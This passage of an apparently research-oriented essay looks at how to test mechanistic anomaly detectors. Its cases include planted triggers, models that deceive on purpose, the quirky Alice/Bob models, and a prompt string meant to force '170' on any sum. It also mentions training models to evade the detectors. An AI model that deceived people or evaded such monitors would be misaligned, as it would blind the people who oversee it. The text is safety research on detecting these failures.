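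The argument applies only partly to detectors of unusual reasons, which don't need to determine whether a model intends to deceive. A new reflex and a new strategy should both count as anomalies. Researchers who plant a trigger also know which inputs contain it. But a detector's success with a planted reflex may be weak evidence that it would catch a strategy. A reflex might depend on a separate mechanism that stands out, whereas a model that decides to deceive could use the same planning and knowledge of people that it uses for honest work.

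Labels are also less certain than they seem, even in the quirky models. The population question asks what the named character *thinks*, so a model that always predicts what the character would say gives Alice's answer and Bob's answer for the same general reason. Johnston and colleagues count the Bob-like cases as anomalous, which is reasonable under a narrower description of the mechanism, but the label then depends on the description chosen. When both characters would give the same answer, the researchers know which name was in the prompt but not whether the model used Bob's rule.

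A commenter on *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* proposed a test that has the same problem. A model is given the sum 78 + 92, either alone or with a string of text designed to make it answer "170" to any sum. It answers correctly both times, apparently for different reasons. Jenner liked the idea but pointed out that when the string leads to the correct answer, it is hard to know how far the string has replaced ordinary addition. Cases where it leads to a wrong answer are clearer, though they may also be much easier to detect.

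This makes it hard to design a test that is both realistic and easy to score. Jenner acknowledges that benchmarks with known answers may all be poor substitutes for realistic cases, and that it may be hard to tell whether they are. He suggests using many benchmarks, each with a different difficulty, and looking for a method that does well on all of them. Researchers could also make the tests harder than necessary by training models to evade the detectors.
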